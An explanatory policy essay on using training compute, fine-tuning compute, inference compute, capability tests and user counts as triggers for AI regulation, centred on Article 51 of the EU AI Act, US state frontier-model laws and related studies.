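# User counts, inference compute and capability tests as triggers for AI regulation alongside training-compute thresholds

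## What training-compute thresholds are, and what else a law could count

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places extra duties on the developer of an AI model if training the model took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. These duties can include testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the threshold for its strictest class of models at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Lawmakers use training compute because it gives an early, rough idea of what a model will be able to do. People disagree about how rough it is, and several other measures are now being considered alongside it: the number of people who use a model, the computation used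 to run it, the computation used to modify it, its test results, and the size of the company behind it.

### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a model, a service or a company within a rule. The duty is what the company must then do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. It cites older examples from outside AI. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law, and US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. A legislature can change the trigger without changing the duty, or the reverse, so even if a threshold covers the wrong firms,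 the duty may still be worth having.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use and had no compute trigger. Software for screening job applicants faced strict rules, while a spam filter did not. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that this scheme worked poorly for a single model used in thousands of products. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had pointed out the gap in 2021.) The Council and the Parliament therefore added a separate regime for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products.

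That regime has two tiers. Every provider, meaning an organisation that develops a model and places it on the market, must write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A free and open-source licence removes some of the basic duties, but only for models not classed as having systemic risk.

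### Training, running and the FLOP

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the parameters as it goes. The big first stage is pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that changes the model's behaviour or adds skills. Inference is when a computer uses the finished model's parameters to answer someone's question. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

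Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres at the time. One A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of those chip-weeks, or roughly 4,400 processors running at full rated speed for twelve weeks.

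Inference compute can be measured per task or in total. Compute per task is the amount a model uses to produce one answer. A developer can raise it by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best, which often gives better results from the same parameters. Inference volume is the compute used for all answers over a period. It grows as people use the model more, and it can be enormous even when each answer uses very little.

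What belongs in the training total is open to argument. Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts everything intended to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute and downstream companies do it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring the total. Yet they also report that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. This is a problem for any law that counts FLOP, because a model can become much more capable while its total barely changes under either method.

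### Why lawmakers counted training compute

The choice of training compute rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's error on its training objective falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Lower error tends to come with better abilities, and more capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands. The connection to compute weakens at each step, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

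They still defend the training-compute threshold, largely for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to book the machines. The firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both.

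The Commission also uses compute for the lower tier. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text, but this is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count as general-purpose.

### Article 51 and Annex XIII

Article 51 of the AI Act sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as carrying systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the Commission's help site for the law, has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

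On the first route, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the field advances. Regulators are supposed to judge this with technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). But under the second paragraph, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof.

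The second route is designation, a decision by the Commission that a named model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those on the first route. The Commission must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, of which there are seven:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the model's modalities, meaning the kinds of input it takes and output it gives, such as text, images or sound;
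- results in benchmarks and other evaluations, along with the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users established in the Union;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act already contains triggers based on data, tests and users, but they don't have the same effect as the compute trigger. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP, whereas signing up a ten-thousandth business customer creates no immediate duty. Reaching that number of business users only creates a presumption on one of the seven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model. The Commission can add benchmarks to the rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Its July 2025 guidelines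 note that until it does, only two events can oblige a provider to notify, and both are measured in compute. The first is crossing 10^25 FLOP. The second is modifying another company's model that has high-impact capabilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the modifier becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A year later, 10^25 was still the only number in Article 51.

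The EU AI Act is unclear about whether wide use is enough by itself, without exceptional ability, for a model to count as a systemic risk. Recital 111 says a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. But the Act's own definition, in Article 3, ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission accepts that a provider can escape the class by proving that its model lacks them. Even then, the Commission reserves the right to designate the same model later under Annex XIII. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, concludes that a reach criterion is legally feasible. That looks like the better reading, since the two user criteria would otherwise have little effect, but only the EU's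 Court of Justice can settle it.

### Four things a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they are a property of, and for each kind they find a precedent in another field.

A legal threshold could be based on the developer, the resources used to make the model, the model itself or its downstream impact. US workplace-safety rules use the size of the firm, partly exempting those with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Thresholds based on resources can count compute or money. A 2024 California bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have used a training cost of $100 million. The Clean Air Act similarly requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants. A threshold based on the model itself could use its score on a test of finding software flaws, much as US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and relies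 on laboratory tests to check it. For downstream impact, the precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies closer scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

The candidates for a new trigger fall into this scheme as follows, with one misfit.

| Candidate | Property of | Earliest moment anyone can know it | Role in the AI Act's systemic-risk class |
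|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cost | Before training, as an estimate | Automatic above 10^25 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Before the modification, as an estimate | Part of the provider's own total; one-third rule for other companies |
| Capability tests | Model | After training | Named in Article 51 and Annex XIII, with no pass mark |
| Number of users | Impact | After release | A criterion for designation |
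| Inference compute | Unclear | During use | None |
| Company size | Developer | At any time | None |

Inference compute does not fit neatly among the other triggers because the term covers two quantities. A regulator can learn something about the model from compute per task, while inference volume is closer to a measure of impact, and neither measures the resources used to develop the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, finds that every existing threshold regime starts from training compute and that none attaches an obligation to inference.

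The column on timing reflects one of three practical questions that Bommasani and colleagues ask about any threshold. A developer who learns only after release that a law covers its model can hardly go back and take more care over the training data. The other two questions are whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether an outsider can verify it. To show why verification matters, they point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and to evidence of widespread noncompliance.

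### Two reasons for adding a trigger

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to ask what the threshold is for, and choose one that fits that purpose, before they turn to those practical questions. The triggers in the table serve two quite different purposes.

The first reason to look beyond training compute is that a model may be more capable than its training compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarises, describe four ways for a developer to reach frontier ability while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The model would then fall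 below both the European and American thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same concern about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. People persuaded by this reason will want a better measure of ability, such as capability tests, fine-tuning compute or compute per task.

The second reason is that a model may do harm because a great many people use it, even if it is unremarkable. Röttger and colleagues make this argument about bias. A chat assistant that leans slightly towards one side of a political question, or falls back on gender stereotypes when asked for a story, has a negligible effect in any single conversation. Over millions of conversations, the effects may add up to a shift in what a society believes. Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the harm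 is probably less severe than what people fear from frontier abilities. But they consider it almost certain that such harm is occurring now, through ordinary use and without malicious intent. Their claim that it is already happening is plausible, but they argue it from a threat model and do not measure the shift.

Confusing the two reasons for regulating a model, its dangerous capabilities and its wide use, leads to bad law. A test of hacking skill misses a popular assistant that gives slanted answers, and a user count misses a dangerous model with fifty customers. The law can also impose the wrong duties, since protecting a model's parameters from theft does nothing about stereotypes in the stories it writes. Heim and Koessler, who want to keep compute as the first filter, separate the two reasons in the same way. They suggest adding capability evaluations to identify the most capable models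 and user numbers to identify the most widely used. They expect more capable models to attract more users, so the same few products will often meet both criteria, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one reason for evidence about the other.

Company size does not directly serve either reason. A legislature can reasonably consider headcount and revenue, since they indicate which companies can afford the duties, but a small laboratory can train a very capable model, and a very large company may only be trying one out.

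## The case for keeping training compute as the first filter

Defenders of training compute as a trigger value it as a first filter, not as a good measure of danger. Developers release far more models than any authority could examine, so the authority needs a quick way to pick out the few that deserve a close look, preferably before anyone can use them. Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for training compute, think it does that job better than any other available number, though they rate its correlation with risk as only "medium", a notch below that of capability tests. Once a model has been picked out, test results would determine what its developer must do.

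In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues come to the same conclusion. So do Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they worry more about how long the measure will last. (Heim is also an author of that study, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.)

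### What the number is good for

The rest of the case depends on the link between compute and ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs go with smaller errors in predicting text. Useful skills improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose small versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Defenders of thresholds answer that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a car crashes. If abilities can appear without warning, a regulator has good reason to look hardest at models larger than any already tested.

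Training compute correlates weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict the score on any single task, according to Erben and colleagues. A regulator worried that a model could help people misuse pathogens, for example, can use its FLOP count only to judge whether the model is large enough to be worth testing.

Training compute is easier to count than the other triggers. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips used, how long they ran and their utilisation, or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. Erben and colleagues would make developers report both figures, because a large gap between them suggests that one is wrong. No standard method exists yet, but Heim and Koessler are not very concerned, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error equals about seven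 weeks of growth.

Heim and Koessler argue that a company can stay below a compute threshold by training its model less, but that with the same methods this produces a weaker and presumably safer model. A developer could stay below a test-score threshold without weakening its model, either by choosing tests that suit it or by building a model that does badly on the regulator's test but keeps the skill the test was meant to find. However, their argument holds only while training methods stay fixed, and most of the problems with compute thresholds arise because methods change.

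A training-compute threshold also spares most universities and start-ups, because few of them spend enough on one model to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rather low rental price and leaving out staff and failed experiments. But the computation that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so in about seven years a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost what 10^25 did in 2024, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms too.

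CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, criticizes the AI Act's thresholds as "unidimensional" because a FLOP count leaves out everything else about a model. It also considers them a departure from the Act's technology-neutral definition of AI systems. Heim and Koessler list the single dimension among the advantages, because people can agree on a compute total more easily than on the quality of a dataset. Both points are fair. A crude count is useful for deciding whether to look at a model, but much less useful for deciding what its developer should then have to do.

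### Matching the duty to the measure

Heim and Koessler apply this idea to drafting laws. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should require a developer to notify the authority and test the model. It can also justify a few precautions, such as guarding the model's parameters against theft, provided the developer may drop them if the tests turn out well. More burdensome and lasting duties should wait for better evidence. They compare this with ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does.

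The AI Act fits this scheme fairly well, since the duties above 10^25 FLOP begin with notification and testing, and a provider may rebut the presumption. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks, which is more than Heim and Koessler would require based on compute alone, so they hope the code of practice under the Act will vary the measures according to test results.

On this view, many duties should not depend on compute. Bias in hiring tools calls for rules about hiring tools, and a model of any size can infringe copyright. A compute threshold can therefore miss these harms and still be useful, as long as other rules cover them.

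Heim and Koessler also rated eleven possible measures against the same list of virtues. The ratings for the six most relevant are below. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, a run that uses it has an effective compute of four times its actual operation count.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before development | Outsiders can verify it |
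|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

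These ratings are Heim and Koessler's own judgements, which they call a first pass, and are not based on experiments. In the table, user numbers do as well as training compute on ease of measurement and resistance to evasion, and better on some risks. They do worse on timing, because a model has no users before release, and they don't reflect dangers such as the theft of an unreleased model. Capability tests also do worse on timing and are easier to game. Effective compute would fix the best-known fault of the raw count, but researchers don't agree on which performance score to adjust by, and an outsider would need to see much of a company's private work to check the result. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now. Inference compute is missing from their list, which seems a larger omission now than in 2024.

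The timing advantage is real but limited. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that it will cross the threshold. They want the developer to notify the authority once it has allocated the compute, three to four weeks before the run, and to file more detail when training ends. Early notice lets the authority prepare staff and tests, but it contains little about risk because there isn't yet a model to assess.

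### Ageing thresholds and growing lists

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. She questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that any fixed threshold could soon be obsolete. She also noted that many techniques that greatly improve a model add nothing to its training FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy, and cite her on this point. But they argue that she judged thresholds as though they had to determine how dangerous a model is, when the purpose of thresholds is to select models for further study.

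That reply doesn't address how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace has held since the AI Act came into force in August 2024, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with roughly a seventh of the compute, which is well under the threshold.

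Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Lowering it as algorithms improve would keep it at the same level of ability, but would also bring in many small developers and overload the regulator. Society may also learn to cope with a given ability, for instance when defenders use AI to repair the software flaws that attackers use AI to find. They therefore treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. Erben and colleagues go further and stop tracking a fixed level of ability. They would use the threshold only to find the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time. They think developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models, so the most advanced ones still tend to use the most compute.

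A regulator who wants early warning of new dangers can let models drop off the list once they are no longer among the most advanced. But if the aim is to cover every model with a dangerous ability, a threshold that rises with the frontier will miss some of them. If a model could help an amateur build a weapon last year, a model with the same ability that takes less compute to train is just as dangerous this year. Erben and colleagues leave open which of the two aims the Act should serve, and I doubt that one threshold can serve both.

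A compute threshold set for general-purpose models can miss specialised biological tools, which need about a hundred times less training compute, according to Heim and Koessler. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a separate threshold made sense, because data quality seems to matter more in that field, the evidence on scaling is thin, and many laboratories could afford to cross it. They would leave small but dangerous models partly to other laws, which only works where such laws exist.

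The opposite worry is that the threshold will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval, median 165), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (median 81). When the paper was written, in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

Their method starts from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will use 40% of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in the two years after. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. The forecast depends on growth continuing and on developers dividing training compute as they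 have in the past, and neither is certain.

Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals are not counts of the models the EU will regulate. Some models will never reach the European market, some will be too old, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose, while companies that modify existing models might add to the number. The overall trend is still hard to dispute.

One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no clear upward trend. That is close to the number Erben and colleagues would like the regulator to examine. But a moving threshold would reduce legal certainty, because whether one company has duties would depend on how much compute another had used, and companies seldom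 publish that figure.

Erben and colleagues suggest instead that the Commission raise the fixed threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, with a moving threshold as a possible complement. They say the 10^25 threshold covers models from previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. This suggests that raising the threshold once would help for only a few years, so the reviews matter more than the new number.

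By late July 2026 the Commission had not taken the advice, although Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. It has more readily changed figures that it can change by itself. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that the consultation paper set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP and that the final version raised it to 10^23 a few months later. The Joint Research Centre says its outside experts informed those guidelines. But it published Erben and colleagues' study in October 2025 with the usual notice that the content does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

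### Counting compute added after the first training run

A threshold that counts only the main training run can miss models that developers improve afterward. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which a developer has a model somewhat below the threshold and wants a stronger one. The developer could train a larger model from scratch and cross the threshold, or continue training the existing model on general data in a second run that is also below the threshold when counted alone. Total compute might be the same either way, but a law that counts each run separately would impose duties only in the first case.

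The AI Act covers this case in principle, because it counts cumulative training compute and Recital 111 names fine-tuning. Biden's order did not mention fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos think the European rule may be too blunt, since it could oblige developers to add up the compute used in every trivial adjustment. Fine-tuning is so cheap and common that by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama.

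They look instead for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably changes a model in general. Under the scaling law they use, a model's error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. They take a 2% fall in error as the smallest change that stands out from random variation. To achieve it, a developer must multiply compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15% and propose to count fine-tuning only when all its rounds together exceed that share.

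The reasoning is clear, but the formula comes from pre-training. Heim and Koessler opposed counting fine-tuning in 2024 partly because no scaling law covered it. Pistillo and Villalobos also give an example that does not work, writing that the rule would make the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25. If compute is simply added up, such a model would need further training worth almost six times its original compute to reach the threshold.

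The case for counting compute used after pre-training has nevertheless grown stronger. The most fine-tuning compute that Heim and Koessler knew of for a language model was about 14% of its pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of its compute budget for R1, its reasoning model, on training after the first stage, and they admit that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. They now recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions, which is a clear change from Heim's earlier position. They also warn that every definition of "cumulative compute" encourages developers to find designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

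### When another company does the modifying

Fine-tuning another company's model is a harder case. The original developer has already done most of the work, and perhaps the testing, so full duties for every modifier would be excessive. The European Commission's guidelines compromise by treating a modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a new model, but one that adds 1.9 × 10^25 does not, although it has used nearly twice the compute that would put a model trained from scratch into the systemic-risk class.

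Modifiers often don't know the original model's total training compute, since many developers keep it secret. If a company can neither know nor estimate the total, the guidelines replace it with the legal threshold. The line is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, a company that couldn't estimate the original's total would become a provider at one-sixth of the compute. This default is sensible because it gives modifiers a reason to find out the total, though it also means that one developer's secrecy can create duties for another.

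The one-third threshold is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, and by their formula it corresponds to a fall in error of about 4%. The higher threshold exempts more companies and larger changes. Even a company that exceeds it would not take on the full set of obligations. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) cites Recital 109 of the Act, which limits a modifier's obligations to the modification itself. The company could, for example, add information on new training data to the existing documents.

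California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Otherwise, the result would have been a "covered model derivative". The compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the European fraction, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. The Californian rule would therefore have become much stricter than the European one as models grew.

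SB 1047 also had a loophole in its definitions, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. The fine-tuning clause applied only if the starting model was already over the threshold, so a developer that started below 10^26 operations and reached that level through further training would apparently have escaped. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, closes the loophole by counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model toward its 10^26 threshold.

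### Learning from another model

Distillation is harder to count, because a "student" model gains much of the ability of a stronger "teacher" without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and whose compute was about a tenth of ChatGPT's. They group distillation with other ways of reusing a finished model, and also describe model expansion, in which the developer adds untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the result. In published experiments, expansion reportedly saved 20% to 76% of the compute. The most awkward case is a company that trains a very large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the student. The product then looks small, although the company has a model far over the threshold.

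They suggest two fixes. The first is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however much compute the student itself used. The second is to lower the threshold for models built by reusing existing ones, in proportion to the compute saved, by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would put the threshold at 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the European Union.

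Counting the teacher's compute seems to me the better rule when one company owns both models, since it knows what it spent on the teacher. It works less well when a developer trains a model on the output of a rival's public chatbot and can only guess at the compute behind it. The tenfold discount has weaker support because the reported savings vary widely. In one experiment, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half, while the reported saving for another student, MiniMA, was a factor of fifty. Under the discount, regulators would also have to find out which developers used distillation, whereas the appeal of counting compute was that nobody had to look inside the training process.

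Compute spent on inference is a further gap, since no total of training FLOP includes it.

### Small modifications, large effects

None of these fractions covers a modification that uses little compute but changes a model substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos say that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities, but they acknowledge exceptions. In one, researchers drastically improved a language model's performance on later tasks with additional training that used between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. For a 6 × 10^25 FLOP model, 1% is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the European threshold. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without making it more capable, for example by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

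In another Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead use behaviour to judge when a modified model differs enough from the original to count as a new one. They propose two ways to do this. One is to test both models and compare their ability profiles or their answers to the same individual questions. The other, which takes less work, is to record something about the modification, such as the method, the compute or the amount of data, and use it to predict how much behaviour will change.

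Checking directly whether a model's behaviour has changed handles cases that compute gets wrong in both directions. Engineers can rewrite a model's software so that it runs faster on different hardware and behaves exactly as before, and there is no benefit in calling the result a new model. A modest round of fine-tuning might make a model highly proficient in chemical or biological weapons, or make it forget what it knew about them. Both change its behaviour, but only the first is a worry.

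Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to give a number for how much a model must change to count as a distinct one, because they consider it a matter of law and policy, and they say that there is no objective cutoff. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. A provider therefore can't test the original model once and declare all later versions safe as long as fine-tuning stays within some limit.

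Comparing behaviour directly is also laborious, because somebody must test each modified model to learn whether the law applies to it, and there are tens of thousands of them. The first filter was meant to avoid that work. The second approach is more workable if somebody first runs the experiments Pacchiardi and colleagues call for, which would modify models by known amounts and measure what changes. Those experiments might show that fine-tuning compute is a useful predictor, perhaps with a fraction very different from one-third, or that the type of data matters far more.

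## The case for counting users

A user count shows how widely a model has spread, whereas training compute and tests of behaviour describe the model itself. Spread matters most when the harm comes from ordinary use repeated many times. Röttger and colleagues make the fullest case for counting users in their study for the Joint Research Centre, and they propose a method for doing it.

### How small biases could add up

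One argument for counting users is that slight biases add up when millions of people use the same assistant. A chat assistant affects what people find out about a subject and the framing they see, and over months this may change what they know or believe. A million human advisers would make different errors that partly cancel out, whereas one model may bias a million conversations in the same direction.

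Besides the political and gender biases already described, Röttger and colleagues mention a model that favours American customs, which could make cultures more alike and serve non-Americans a little worse. Another might give misleading answers about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have such faults, even if it is not near the frontier.

Proponents of counting users claim that the milder harms of wide reach are almost certainly already under way, not that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. Because these harms come from ordinary use, a developer can't prevent them by blocking suspicious customers and has to find and correct them in other ways.

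Röttger and colleagues consider only the wide use of a single model, because the AI Act regulates individual models. They leave out the effects of AI in general, such as job losses, and the dangers of using a model in critical places such as hospitals. Counting users per model can also miss the combined effect of several models that share a bias. If five assistants with two million users each have the same bias, their effect on public opinion may be much like that of one assistant with ten million users, but none of them would reach a threshold of five million. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) treats such correlated failures as a separate level of systemic risk.

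### Who counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose software sends requests to the model. It excludes people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If indirect exposure counted, almost every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model, and the measure would be useless to a regulator.

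The definition leaves out some of the people a model can harm most. A job applicant may lose an interview because of a model that only the employer used. Other parts of the AI Act cover some of these cases by regulating the use of AI in hiring, lending and criminal justice.

The organisation that runs the model for users has to count them. Röttger and colleagues call this organisation the "model provider", but "provider" has a different meaning in the AI Act, so "host" is clearer here. A host may be the developer, a cloud company or a business that runs a model for its own staff. The study excludes people who run a model privately on their own machines, since they are unlikely to change a count in the millions much.

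People reach a hosted model in two main ways. One is a user interface, such as a website or a phone app. The other is an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. Röttger and colleagues would have hosts record up to three numbers for each model:

- registered users of an interface who send more than N requests to the model within a time T;
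- unique IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) that send more than N requests in that time, where the interface needs no registration;
- API users who send more than N requests in that time.

They suggest one month for T. N should be above one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. IP addresses are the noisier measure, because one person may connect from home, from work and through a service that hides the connection's origin. For APIs, they prefer counting users to counting access keys, since one customer can create many keys and a key is not tied to any one model. They also reject counting requests, because one customer can send millions.

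This kind of count doesn't measure what people talk about or for how long. Someone who sends eleven messages in a month counts the same as someone who spends every evening with the assistant, though the heavier user is presumably more exposed to its biases.

### Reporting and adding up

Collecting these figures from every host would be excessive, so Röttger and colleagues start with a reporting threshold. A host would add up its users across all its general-purpose models, through both interfaces and APIs, and would have to report only if the total passed a set number. They prefer this to a threshold based on revenue or headcount because a small company can serve many people. Once over the threshold, a host would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below it.

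Each month the host would send the authority a file with one line per model and the three counts as columns. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all hosts. Reach would become a factor in deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk only if the total exceeded a second number, the trigger threshold.

To see what the total does and doesn't mean, suppose three hosts offer the same model in the EU and N is ten requests a month. The developer runs a chat app and an API, a cloud company offers only an API, and a language-learning app buys its access from the cloud company.

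| Host | What it counts | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Registered users of the chat app | 2,000,000 |
| Developer | IP addresses using the chat without an account | 300,000 |
| Developer | API users | 40,000 |
| Cloud company | API users | 5,000 |
| Language-learning app | Registered users | 900,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,245,000** |

Now suppose that only 240,000 people are behind the 300,000 IP addresses, that 30,000 of the developer's API users also use its chat app, and that 250,000 of the language learners do too. The learning app is also one of the cloud company's 5,000 API users. Together these overlaps add 340,001 to the total. The real number of people is about 2.9 million, so the total is about 12% too high. If the trigger threshold were three million, the model would be counted as crossing it even though fewer than three million people use it.

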